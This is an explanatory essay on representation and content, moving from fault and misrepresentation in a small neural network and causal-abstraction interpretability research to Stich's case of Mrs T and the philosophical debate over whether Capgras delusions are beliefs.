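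In the network with the output fault, h3 and h4 still carry the full bit. Given (1, 1, 0, 1), they correctly indicate that the second pair differ. The state is accurate but has lost part of the effect it should have. Changing h3 and h4 still changes the output when the first pair differ.

### Faulty comparers, or flawless at something else

These diagnoses assume that both networks are supposed to compare the two pairs. But each broken network follows another rule without a single error.

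With the input fault, the network outputs "yes" exactly when "the first pair match" and "x3 is no greater than x4" are both true or both false. Described this way, h3 and h4 stand for whether x3 is greater than x4, and they always represent this correctly. With the output fault, the network follows the rule "if the second pair match, so do the first". Here h3 and h4 still stand for whether the second pair match, but they are supposed to have a different effect. When only the second pair differ, the correct output under this rule is "yes", so the state has the effect it should. We can remove the misrepresentation by revising the state's content, and the missing effect by revising the rule the state is supposed to serve.

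Geiger and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They imagine a network that the simple description fits almost perfectly, and note that some more complicated description will fit it exactly. We can say that the network misrepresents something only if we prefer the simple description, even though it fits less well. They suggest several reasons for preferring it.

One reason is simplicity. It would be a good reason if a network compared thousands of pairs correctly and failed on one, since an exact description would have to list the exception. It is a weak reason for the two broken networks here, because each network's exact description just replaces one test for equality with an "if" or a "no greater than", which is no more complicated.

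Generalisation is more useful, because rival descriptions can make different predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child is working out whether each pair match, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. We can test the small network by allowing 2 as an input. When the only inputs are 0 and 1, x3 and x4 match exactly when their sum is even. The pair (0, 2) also has an even sum, but the intact network treats it as a difference, so the network does not merely register whether x3 + x4 is even.

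But the same test counts against calling the network with the input fault a comparer. If each input can be 0, 1 or 2, it gets 27 of 81 answers wrong, and all 27 errors are the ones we would expect if it computed "no greater than". Describing it as a comparer that fails on (0, 1) would not have led us to expect its failure on (0, 2). The intact network doesn't compare all numbers correctly either. Given (200, 0, 1, 0), it outputs 0.01, or "no", although both pairs differ. It makes this mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. Generalisation supports calling it a comparer within a certain range, but something else has to make that range the relevant one.

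A third reason is what somebody built or trained the network to do. These weights were chosen so that the network would compare pairs, so both changes are faults, just as a stuck float is. For a trained network, the standard is the task that determined its selected function. That standard can justify calling a network faulty even if a simple rule describes exactly what it does. But the training data may fit several rules, as Jones's past sums fitted both addition and quus. If the larger number came first in every training example where the second pair differed, the network with the input fault would have a perfect score. We could then call it faulty only by appealing to what the trainers intended, or to why a network that did well on these examples was worth keeping.

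Finally, the network may belong to a larger system that treats some of the network's outputs as errors. Geiger and colleagues, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner, suggest that such a system might tend to correct the network, so that accurate comparison becomes an ideal the system moves it towards. This ideal has an advantage over the training target because it can apply to a network whose origins nobody knows. Researchers can also test for it, since it depends on what would happen next.

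Marking an answer wrong does not always lead to a correction, however. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the output. With the output fault, all four errors come from a total of −0.01, which becomes 0. A tiny change in any weight still leaves the total negative and the output at 0, so these four inputs give training no signal. If the targets are the outputs of the intact network, the other 12 inputs require no change, and no amount of such training would remove the fault. If correction is what makes the network a faulty comparer, this network is not one unless something else can correct it, such as an engineer who resets the weight. Requiring only that its answers be treated as wrong also has a problem, because the judges can be mistaken, as in the village where everybody forgot to carry.

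Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single true division into meaningful parts. They think researchers should choose a description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, someone who only wants to predict a broken network's outputs should use its exact rule, and someone who has to repair it should treat it as a faulty comparer. This is sensible advice about explanation but less satisfying as an account of error. With the input fault, the same inner state is false if the network is described as a faulty comparer and true if it is described by its exact rule, and it would be odd if the state were false only for the person doing the repairs.

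### Mappings that let any network run any algorithm

So far it has been clear which units correspond to "the second pair match". But trained networks usually spread information across many units, and each unit helps carry several kinds of information. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no grouping of units corresponded to the simple description. They found a correspondence after rotating the axes they used to describe the activity, much as one can describe a position by how far north-east it is instead of how far north and how far east.

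Researchers find such rotations with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation so that copying values along the new axes changes the output as the simple description predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports that networks trained on the task learned states that represent whether the items in each pair match, and that these states could not be broken down into representations of the individual items.

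Allowing researchers to redescribe a network's activity raises the question of how far they can go. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that works out whether the first pair match but doesn't use the result. Instead, it calculates the final answer from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output. No part of the circuit stands for "the second pair match". But researchers can define a variable for this by comparing the final answer with the unused result, since the second pair match exactly when these two agree. With suitably complicated interventions, which replace whole operations in the circuit instead of setting values, the circuit then satisfies the same definition as one that really compares the pairs step by step.

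In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough notion of running a program, almost anything runs almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causes and effects would prevent this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it does not if the mapping between network and algorithm can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

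- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to have somewhere to put each step of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem relies heavily on the condition that different inputs produce different inner states. If every inner state identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table from each state to whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input. The theorem doesn't apply to the small network, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical inner states. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet this condition before training, ignoring rounding.

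Their experiments suggest that the problem is practical too. They trained a network on a version of the pairs task in which each item was a list of four numbers. When they allowed only linear mappings, such as rotations, they could find the simple description's variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. With more complicated mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Such mappings also achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

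They then gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names, then selects the person who isn't doing the giving. They could align it perfectly with models with random weights. It is hard to see how a successful alignment could then be evidence of what a network represents, because the mapping must be performing most of the computation.

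Sutter and colleagues suggest several limits on the mappings. Researchers could allow only linear mappings if they have reason to think the network stores the relevant information in that form. In the language experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained. But some networks seem to store information in other forms, which linear mappings would miss. Researchers could instead weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has found a principled way to set that trade-off. They could also test the mapping on new material. The complicated mapping failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

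*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further precautions. Each variable in the simple description should correspond to a separate group of variables in the system. The test should penalise mappings that ignore real causal influences. Researchers should change several variables at once as well as one at a time. According to the paper, these precautions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

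Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. If a mapping lets someone control a network exactly as an algorithm predicts, they count the network as implementing the algorithm, however contrived the mapping is. But they don't think every such claim is explanatory. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs, which a contrived mapping is unlikely to do. They cite research in which variables located by linear mappings helped to predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Their position is reasonable, but it means that a claim of implementation alone is very weak evidence about content.

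Linear mappings can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and connecting it to nothing downstream, so that it cannot affect the output. But a mapping can choose an axis halfway between this unit and the direction in the model's activity that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If a researcher then copies the value along this axis from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the difference in gender shifts the activity towards a plural verb. The model appears to choose the verb by the subject's gender, although it never does. The paper reports that distributed alignment search finds spurious features of this kind in real models, on agreement and on two-digit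 addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A spurious feature of this kind has the right causes and the right effects, but they are in different parts of the model that only the intervention connects. To show that a state represents something, researchers therefore need evidence that the activity responding to the right condition leads to the activity producing the right behaviour when nobody intervenes. This is easy to check in the small network, because h3 and h4 are the only route from the second pair to the output.

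## A woman who says McKinley was assassinated: whether psychology needs content

Like the units in the small network, a belief has its usual effects only in combination with others. Someone who believes that a president was assassinated will conclude that he is dead only if they also know that assassination kills people. The American philosopher Stephen Stich described a woman who had lost that kind of knowledge. He used her case in his argument that scientific psychologists should stop classifying mental states by their content.

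### Mrs T

Stich tells Mrs T's story in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. She was a real person who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still often told people about it. In her seventies she began to forget recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she could not say what a president did or who George Washington was.

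A few weeks before the woman died, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she didn't remember whether he was alive or dead, and she could not say what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether she herself had died. When asked about McKinley again, she gave the same answer.

Stich idealises the case by supposing that the illness erased memories but left her reasoning intact, although real patients often lose other abilities too. He pictures her beliefs as sentences on a screen in her head, from which the disease has wiped nearly everything except "McKinley was assassinated".

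What Mrs T says is true, so she is not misrepresenting anything. Her memory is damaged, but the one state that survives may be working properly. It is unclear whether that state is still a belief that McKinley was assassinated. Such a belief should lead her to conclude that he is dead, to be puzzled if she hears that he is coming to lunch, and to wonder whether she was wrong if she reads that he died of pneumonia. Hers does none of this, though it still produces the right answer to one question. It has also kept what Stich calls its causal potential, meaning that if someone could restore everything else she used to believe, the state would combine with those beliefs exactly as before.

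A theory that identifies beliefs by their potential causes and effects therefore implies that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. Nearly everyone Stich asked said she did not believe it. He later came to distrust this kind of evidence. In *Replies to Critics*, he says he had relied on his own intuitions and those of a handful of colleagues and graduate students, and that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's.

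### When the belief stops

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the book, Stich denies that there was a moment when Mrs T lost the belief. On his view, as she forgot one thing after another, her belief became less and less like the one other people express by saying "McKinley was assassinated".

Stich builds this into his account of what we mean when we say what someone believes. On his account, if her doctor says, "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated," the doctor means roughly that Mrs T is in a belief state similar to the one that would normally lead the doctor to say "McKinley was assassinated". Two belief states can be similar in their potential causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Which of these matters most depends on the context, just as the Soviet Union was more like Canada in a discussion of climate but more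 like Cuba in one about politics.

A second story about Mrs T shows how much context can affect whether we say she has a belief. Stich imagines an experiment in which she sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenters tell her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated or the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich says we can hardly avoid explaining her action by saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated. Her brain is in the same condition as in the first story, but now we care about an inference she can still make.

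One could explain both stories by attributing a different content to Mrs T's belief. Perhaps she believes only that the words "McKinley was assassinated" are true, as a child might believe that "E = mc²" is true without knowing any physics. That would be enough for her to answer the question and choose the red button, because the experimenters use the same words. If they had told her to press red if somebody murdered McKinley, she might have had no idea what to do. But that wouldn't show which belief she has, because she would also be stuck if she believed that McKinley was assassinated but had forgotten that assassination is a kind of murder.

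### Stich's case against content

Stich concluded that content is a poor basis for a science of behaviour. Ascriptions of content are vague, and they change with the context and with who is making them. On his account, another patient with the same losses could truly say that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated, while her doctor could truly deny it.

Vagueness is the least serious of these complaints, and Stich notes that context can make a judgement of similarity very precise. An expert who calls a forgery "very similar" to a Rembrandt means a much closer resemblance than a gallery visitor who says the same of two portraits. Ascriptions also don't become subjective because they depend on the ascriber. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, point out that once we know who is speaking, it can be a fact whether the other person is in the sort of state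 that would make the speaker say the same words. They object to accounts like Stich's for a different reason. A three-year-old who hears his father talking philosophy may realise that his father has beliefs the child could not express. That thought would contradict itself if a belief had to be something the child could put into words. Stich could perhaps answer that the child is thinking of a belief unlike any of his own.

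The more important complaint is that content groups states by more than their causal powers. Stich's example is two young men, Tom and Dick, who are both bored by politics. Tom lives in the twentieth century and has heard a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, always under the nickname "Ike". Dick lives in Victorian England and has heard the same few things about an invented public figure, Reginald Angell-James, whose nickname was also "Ike". When asked about Ike, each says he was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. The two states have the same potential causes and effects, but Tom's is about Eisenhower and Dick's is about Angell-James. If Angell-James never played golf, Dick's belief is false but Tom's is true.

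Content also groups together states that work very differently. If a sighted person and a blind person both hear that there is a cat in the next room, we say they have formed the same belief, although only one of them could have formed it by looking. When a bear attacks a man, he and a bystander may both believe that it is attacking him, but he rolls into a ball while the bystander runs for help. To predict what they will do, we need to know which of them thinks of the victim as "me".

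### The autonomy principle

Five years before the book, Stich (1978) had given a more general argument in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, based on what he called the principle of psychological autonomy. Under this principle, a theory that explains behaviour may use only properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica, so a person's history and surroundings matter only through the effects they have left inside the person.

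The principle has some intuitive support. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or may merely believe it because of a friend's lucky guess. Jones writes the same answer either way, so a psychologist needs only the belief to explain it.

Stich then argues that many beliefs fail the same test. He believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A replica of him made a moment ago would also say so, but the replica would be wrong, since it has never tasted any wine. Stich reasons that if one belief is true and the other false, they are not the same belief. But he and the replica share every property that the principle allows psychologists to use. Believing that he has tasted the wine is therefore not one of those properties, and psychologists cannot use it to explain why he says he has tasted it.

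The inference from a difference in truth to a difference in belief is questionable. In an appendix, Stich admits that if two candidates each expect to win the next election, we can naturally say that they have the same belief, although at most one of them is right. He therefore restricts his conclusion to theories that treat belief as a relation between a person and something that represents the world as being a certain way.

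A critic might also say that Stich and the replica share a basic belief, and that his history merely adds something to it, just as being right for good reasons turns a belief into knowledge. Stich replies that whatever they share does not refer to either of them in particular and is neither true nor false, so he sees little reason to call it a belief.

Mrs T's case does not depend on the autonomy principle, because the change was inside her head and a replica of her in old age would have the same gaps. The principle is a problem for contents that depend on the outside world, whereas her case challenges the idea that a state keeps its content when related beliefs are lost. A theory of content could meet one of these objections and still be defeated by the other.

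### Describing her without content

Stich's alternative was to describe mental states by their form and by how they cause one another. Such a theory would describe Mrs T as having the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" but having lost "People who are assassinated die". People usually derive a third sentence, "McKinley died", from two sentences of these forms, but she has only one of them. This explains both her answer about McKinley's fate and her silence about whether he is alive, without anyone having to decide whether she believes that he was assassinated.

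That is an advantage, but the blind listener shows that the theory may miss some regularities. If a blind person and a sighted person are both allergic to cats and hear that there is one in the next room, both will stay out. A theory that classified their states by everything that could cause them would treat these as separate facts about different kinds of state. Egan (1989) argued that theories like Stich's miss a large class of regularities in behaviour that theories based on content easily explain. Stich could group states by only some of their causes and effects, but he would need a reason for choosing those. The obvious reason is that they are the ones that matter to a belief about a cat, and that reason depends on the belief's content.

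### Fodor's laws

Fodor thought that psychology needs such regularities and that they are laws about content. For example, if people want something and believe an action will get it, they tend to perform the action, other things being equal. He wrote that giving up explanations of this kind would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in our species' history. According to *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), he thought it would take a respectable science to save them, one whose states can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations people already use to explain one another.

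He accepted something very close to the autonomy principle, because he thought that sciences should classify things by their causal powers. If one man can lift a chair and another cannot because someone has nailed it to the floor, their biceps may still be equally strong. Similarly, if Tom and Dick changed places before hearing any stories, each would end up with a belief about the other's Ike. Fodor therefore proposed that psychologists use "narrow content", which is a function from a person's context to the ordinary content of their belief. For Tom and Dick it would give

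n(Tom's context) = Eisenhower played golf
n(Dick's context) = Angell-James played golf

Both men have the same n, so a single law can cover them. But n by itself is neither true nor false, just as "I am hungry" is neither until somebody says it. Jones and colleagues suspect that states classified this way do not meet Fodor's own conditions.

Another way to protect the laws is to reject the autonomy principle. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* denies that sciences always classify things without regard to their surroundings, so a psychology that breaks this rule would not be unscientific for that reason. Biologists already seem to break it if an organ's function depends on its history. By 1991, Stich himself no longer found the principle obvious and was not sure it was true.

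### Whether reference survives forgetting

Neither of these moves helps with Mrs T, whose trouble is that she has lost so many other beliefs. Fodor answered such cases by denying that a belief's content depends on the beliefs around it. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), one of his reasons was that such dependence would threaten psychological laws. If everything else a person believed affected what they meant by "rain", perhaps no two people would share a belief about rain, and a law about people who expect rain would apply to one person at most.

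On Fodor's view, what a concept means depends on its connection with things in the world, and having the concept does not depend on what one knows. Fodor (2004) contrasts this with psychologists' usual assumption that someone who has a concept can tell what it applies to from what it doesn't. If Fodor is right, Mrs T could have forgotten everything she knew about assassination and still have the concept. She would still believe that McKinley was assassinated and would only be unable to draw conclusions from it.

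Another of Stich's examples makes this seem less strange. He says that Americans call a curly, bitter salad leaf "chicory" and a smooth one "endive", while the British use the names the other way round. John, an American who hates salad, has heard that chicory is bitter but couldn't tell the two plants apart. Most people Stich asked were still inclined to say that John's belief is about chicory, and that an equally ignorant Englishman who says "chicory is bitter" has a belief about endive. So a belief can be about something the believer couldn't recognise. But Mrs T doesn't even know that assassination has anything to do with death, while John at least knows that chicory is a vegetable.

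Theories that tie content to reference also disagree about what links a state to what it refers to. If the link is historical, it survives her illness, because she did learn the word from people who used it for political killings. If the link depends on what would activate her state now, it may be gone, since news of another assassination might not affect that state unless the report used the same word. Fodor's own account, asymmetric dependence, is of this second kind, so it isn't clear that he could say she still has the concept.

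### Success and failure

Nicholas Shea accepts much of Stich's picture of how the mind works but draws a different conclusion. In *Naturalising Representational Content* (2013), he grants that someone could in principle describe every step from stimulation to bodily movement without mentioning content. This description would be true of the system whatever its surroundings. But it leaves out how the system deals with those surroundings, and in particular why its movements succeed or fail.

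The red button illustrates this, although it is not Shea's example. A description of the sentences in Mrs T's head can explain why she presses red, but it can't by itself explain why pressing red stops the shocks. The experimenters set the buttons according to what happened in 1901, so she succeeds because her state matches those events. If she had misremembered, she would have pressed green and the shocks would have continued. Dretske used content to explain how a state came to have its effects, whereas Shea uses it to explain how well those effects turn out.

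Stich could reply that his description can include McKinley's death and the wiring of the buttons without mentioning content. Shea suggests that content is a real property made up of relations between a system and its environment, not something over and above such facts. In the environment the system belongs to, its inner states correlate with things outside it, and its outputs have effects that evolution, learning or training has favoured. Mentioning content shows how the system's inner organisation lets it perform its task in that environment, which a list of the separate facts would not make obvious.

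This may not cover Mrs T. In his later book, Shea sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases and develops his theory for simpler states, such as those that guide a person's steps along a crowded pavement. So he gives a good reason to keep content in much of psychology, but doesn't settle whether Mrs T still has her belief.

### Egan's gloss

Egan's position lies between Stich's and Shea's. One of her examples is a theory of how people reach for things. The brain works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints, and where the target is from the eyes and the position of the head. It then subtracts one from the other:

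X_dv = X_t − X_ee

Here X_t is the position of the target, X_ee is the position of the hand, and X_dv is the movement needed. If a cup is at (30, 50) and the hand is at (10, 20), in centimetres, the hand has to move by (20, 30). A further computation turns this into changes in the joints. Egan notes that a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The mathematics specifies what the mechanism does without any reference to hands or cups.

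In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan says the theory proper consists of this mathematical description, the steps and structures that carry it out, and facts about what the inner states normally vary with. In her view, these are enough to explain why the hand reaches the cup and why it sometimes misses. As with the toad's prey detector, saying what a state *represents* is only a gloss. The gloss is useful here because it connects the subtraction to the original question about reaching for cups. It also helps researchers keep track of what is going on inside the system, and it can serve as a placeholder in a theory until someone finds the mechanism.

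A gloss still has to fit the facts. Nobody could justify saying that these states represent share prices unless the states tracked those prices. But more than one gloss may fit, and then the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. For a frog, "fly" suits a biologist explaining how frogs live in their surroundings, and "small dark moving thing" suits one explaining how their eyes work.

Egan's theory proper already includes relations to the environment, so she and Shea disagree about less than it first appears. Shea thinks those relations help make up a content that the state really has, while Egan thinks they limit which contents a theorist may choose, and that the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

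Stich thinks that Egan's content differs from the everyday kind. A researcher who modelled Mrs T's vision would describe what its states represent in the same way before and after her illness, because forgetting who McKinley was does not change how her eyes pick out edges. His 1983 argument therefore does not apply to content of this kind. He also came to think that psychology does use everyday content. Research on biased judgement, and on how children come to understand other people's minds, regularly refers to beliefs and desires, and he now accepts that it is flourishing science. He finds this puzzling because he still suspects that everyday ascriptions have all the faults he listed, and he cannot say how psychologists overcome them.

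### Whether the state does any representing

The philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do in order to earn the name "representation", a demand known as the job description challenge. Egan lists five conditions from his 2007 book:

- A representation should work sufficiently like familiar examples, such as maps and sentences.
- Its content should be causally relevant to what it does.
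- The theory should not make nearly everything a representation.
- The theory should not presuppose abilities such as understanding.
- The theory should not explain representation away, for example by reducing it to a state that merely passes a signal along.

A doorbell's wiring fails this test. It signals that someone has pressed the button, but we can explain everything it does without treating the current as a representation of a visitor. The state for the cup's position does better, because the brain compares it with the state for another position and uses the result to plan a movement, much as a sailor uses a mark on a chart.

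Egan's account of what content is meets the conditions less well than the state itself does. She says that a representation has its effects because of its vehicle, so her account fails the second condition if that condition requires content to do some of the causing. It may also fail the fifth, because she thinks the theory proper can explain the hand's success without the gloss. The gloss also depends on a theorist with purposes, whose own thoughts must have content. That would be a serious problem for an account of how anything comes to have content at all, but it isn't for an account of how neuroscientists use the word "represents". Egan could say that Ramsey asks too much, but then she needs some other way to show that these states are more than doorbell wires.

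If Mrs T's state only turns one question into one answer, it looks like a doorbell wire. In the button experiment it does more, because she combines it with an instruction she has never heard before. This is recognisably what a representation does, though the state might represent a killing or only a form of words. The result also depends on Stich's assumption that she can still reason, since he imagined the experiment and nobody tried it on the real Mrs T.

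### What a partly filled role is worth

Suppose a new carer hears that Mrs T still believes McKinley was assassinated. On Stich's 1983 view, this report will help the carer predict Mrs T's answers to a few questions but will mislead the carer about nearly everything else, so a list of the sentences she has kept would be more useful. If content depends on a historical tie to assassinations, the report is true, but laws about belief will predict Mrs T's behaviour only where she also has the other beliefs those laws depend on.

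Extending Shea's view to beliefs would make the ascription useful wherever her success depends on what really happened to McKinley, as it does with the buttons. For Egan, its usefulness depends on what the psychologist is trying to find out. "McKinley was assassinated" is a reasonable gloss for a psychologist studying which old memories survive the illness, but a poor one for someone studying what she understands about death.

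The carer could also try teaching her that people who are assassinated die. If Stich's idealised story is right, she should then conclude, without further help, that McKinley is dead. A theory that refers only to the form of her sentences predicts this too, so the result wouldn't show which content she has or whether psychology needs content. But if she learned the new fact and still didn't draw the conclusion, her old state would have lost some of its causal potential, and not just the related beliefs it used to work with. Even someone who thinks its content survived would then have reason to doubt that it was still a belief.

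## A man who says his wife is an impostor: belief without its usual effects

After a car crash, a British teacher named Alan Davies insisted that the crash had killed his wife Christine and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable around her and successfully sued the other driver for his distress. Ellis and Lewis (2001) report that a psychiatrist told the court he had Capgras delusion. People with this delusion say that a lookalike has replaced someone they know, usually a partner or close relative.

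Mrs T had forgotten what assassination was, so she could not conclude that McKinley was dead. Many people with Capgras delusion know what wives and impostors are, but they don't do much of what one would expect of someone whose wife had vanished. Psychiatrists usually call the delusion a belief, but many philosophers disagree, and the dispute depends on what makes a state a belief.

### A face that produces no extra response

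In *Capgras syndrome*, Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997) describe DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He seemed intelligent and lucid, but he said of his father, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't." He suggested that his real father might have paid the man to take care of him. When either parent telephoned, DS accepted that it was really them.

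A familiar face normally causes a slight emotional reaction, which makes the sweat ducts in the skin fill a little and the skin conduct electricity better. To measure this, the researchers attached electrodes to two of DS's fingers and showed him photographs of his family, celebrities such as Albert Einstein, and strangers, each for two seconds.

All six students who took the same test responded more strongly on average to familiar faces, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. One student averaged 0.76 microsiemens, a unit of conductance, for familiar faces and 0.15 for strangers. DS took the test three times, and the difference was not significant in any session. His averages for familiar and unfamiliar faces were 0.12 and 0.03 in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. But each session included only three to seven familiar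 faces, and the first pair of averages looks much like a student's, so DS's results are weak evidence by themselves.

Better evidence comes from *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), which compared five Capgras patients with five members of the public and five psychiatric patients on similar medication. The Capgras patients' bodies responded no differently to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but responded normally to sounds.

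The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young had predicted this in 1990. Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot consciously recognise faces, still have a stronger bodily response to faces they used to know than to strangers' faces. Ellis and Young suggested that Capgras delusion is the reverse. On their account, the patient recognises his wife's face but lacks the usual reaction to it, and he explains the conflict by deciding that she is someone else. If the fault affects only faces, that would also explain why DS accepted his parents on the telephone.

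However, a man who no longer reacts to his wife's face could conclude that his feelings had changed. *What is Capgras delusion* therefore proposes a second fault, in how patients evaluate hypotheses. The missing reaction suggests that a stranger has replaced her, and the second fault allows that idea to become a belief. Even two faults don't seem to explain every case. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) examined the medical records of 34 patients in north London. Four of them spoke only of impostors of people who were not partners or relatives. One of the 34 had a delusion about the population of Great Britain, most of whose faces had never been familiar to the patient.

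### What patients do about the impostor

Some patients attack the person they take for an impostor. *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes* (Förstl, Almeida and colleagues, 1991) reviewed 260 published cases of Capgras and related delusions and found reports of violence in 46. *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending* (Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell, 2025) searched for cases of severe violence, such as murder, and found 16, 13 of them involving Capgras delusion. But doctors are more likely to publish a case if the patient killed someone, so neither review shows how common violence is.

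Currell and colleagues used routine records, which should be less biased in this way. Fourteen of the 34 patients thought that the impostor meant harm and six were verbally hostile, but the records mentioned no physical violence. Even if 5 per cent of patients with this delusion were violent, a group this small would include no violent patient about one time in six.

Violence is a poor test of belief anyway, because a man who found a stranger in his wife's place would be more likely to ask where she was, call the police or go looking for her. Philosophers often point out that many patients never search for the missing person, although the London study gives no figure for this. *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions* (Miyazono and Bortolotti, 2014) quotes Stone and Young, who found a "curious asynchrony" between what many patients say and what they do. The paper also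 describes a husband who said a double had replaced his wife, but who treated the "double" gently and with affection.

What a patient should do also depends on what else he thinks. Davies thought his wife was dead, so he had no reason to search for her. If DS's father had hired a pleasant man to look after him, DS had no reason to be hostile to that man.

Patients usually hold on to the claim whatever anyone says against it. Instead of arguing, DS's father walked into his son's room, announced that he had sent the impostor to China, and introduced himself as the real father. DS then told the researchers that his father had brought him to see them and that the other man had gone back to China. A week later he said that the impostor had returned. DS could draw sensible conclusions from his delusion and accept news that fitted it, but he did not give it up.

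The table lists what should affect a person's belief that an impostor has replaced their wife or parent, and what that belief should cause. The figures are from Currell and colleagues.

| What the belief should do | Signs that the delusion does it | Signs that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| respond to signs that this is someone else | the usual reaction to the face is missing; 6 of 34 patients mentioned a physical difference | DS ignored the evidence of his parents' voices once he could see them |
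| weaken when the evidence is against it | DS accepted his father for a few days | the delusion came back |
| lead to further conclusions | DS supposed that his father was paying the man | DS found the pretence surprising but did not doubt it |
| cause suspicion, or worry about the missing person | 14 of 34 patients thought the impostor meant harm | one husband was affectionate towards the "double" |
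| lead the patient to say so | patients assert it sincerely | |
| guide other actions | Davies sued; a few patients have attacked the "impostor" | many live with the "impostor" much as before |

### Belief, imagining or something in between

Miyazono and Bortolotti set out the main argument that delusions are not beliefs. A state is a belief only if it has the causes and effects that are distinctive of belief. Many delusions do not have them, so those delusions are not beliefs.

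Some philosophers, including Lisa Bortolotti, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, hold that delusions are beliefs, though irrational ones. Patients say they believe their delusions, and the psychiatrists who know them usually agree. Patients with other delusions have acted on them, with serious consequences. One man thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds.

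Miyazono and Bortolotti suggest that patients who don't act on their delusions may lack motivation rather than belief. Schizophrenia often brings depression, blunted emotions and a loss of confidence, any of which could stop someone acting on an ordinary belief. This explanation is plausible for a patient who does very little of anything, but it fits the affectionate husband less well, because he was motivated enough to be kind to the woman in front of him. Stone and Young thought that the gap between words and actions might be typical of delusions that follow brain injury, which need not affect motivation the way schizophrenia does.

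The philosopher Gregory Currie thinks that such patients imagine that an impostor has replaced someone and mistake this imagining for a belief. That would explain why evidence has so little effect on them, why they so often fail to act, and why they sound sincere, since they think they believe what they say. But merely imagining something seems unlikely to lead a person to file a lawsuit over it. Currie's account also requires patients to have a false belief about their own minds, which must be about as hard to correct as the delusion itself. This second false belief does fit the husband better, because a man who only thinks he believes that his wife has gone has no reason to look for her.

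Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. He thinks that someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing, and that many deluded patients are in this position. Andy Egan (not the Egan of the earlier sections) proposes that delusions are "bimaginations", states with some features of belief and some of imagination.

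One could object that these proposals only restate the table. Schwitzgebel could accept this, because he thinks there is no further fact about whether a patient believes the delusion once we have listed what the patient is disposed to do. But the list doesn't explain why a man would talk as if his wife were gone but act as if she were still there. Shaun Gallagher suggests that some patients live in two realities at once. A man may be convinced in his delusional reality that the nurses are poisoning him, while in everyday reality he knows they are harmless and eats the food they bring.

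*A new defence of doxasticism about delusions* (2018) rejects the requirement that beliefs have rational or behavioural effects and explains belief in terms of conscious experience instead. If so, failing to act on a delusion is no evidence that it isn't a belief. But people keep their beliefs while they sleep, so such an account has to include a readiness to have the experience. It must also explain why beliefs are usually such a good guide to what people will do.

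Some patients may believe their delusions while others do not. As Noordhof notes in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, many who deny that delusions are essentially beliefs accept that some delusions involve beliefs, and some of their opponents make a similar concession. Davies's discomfort and his lawsuit are good evidence that he believed his wife was dead. The evidence is weaker for the affectionate husband, who seems to have done little more than say that his wife was missing.

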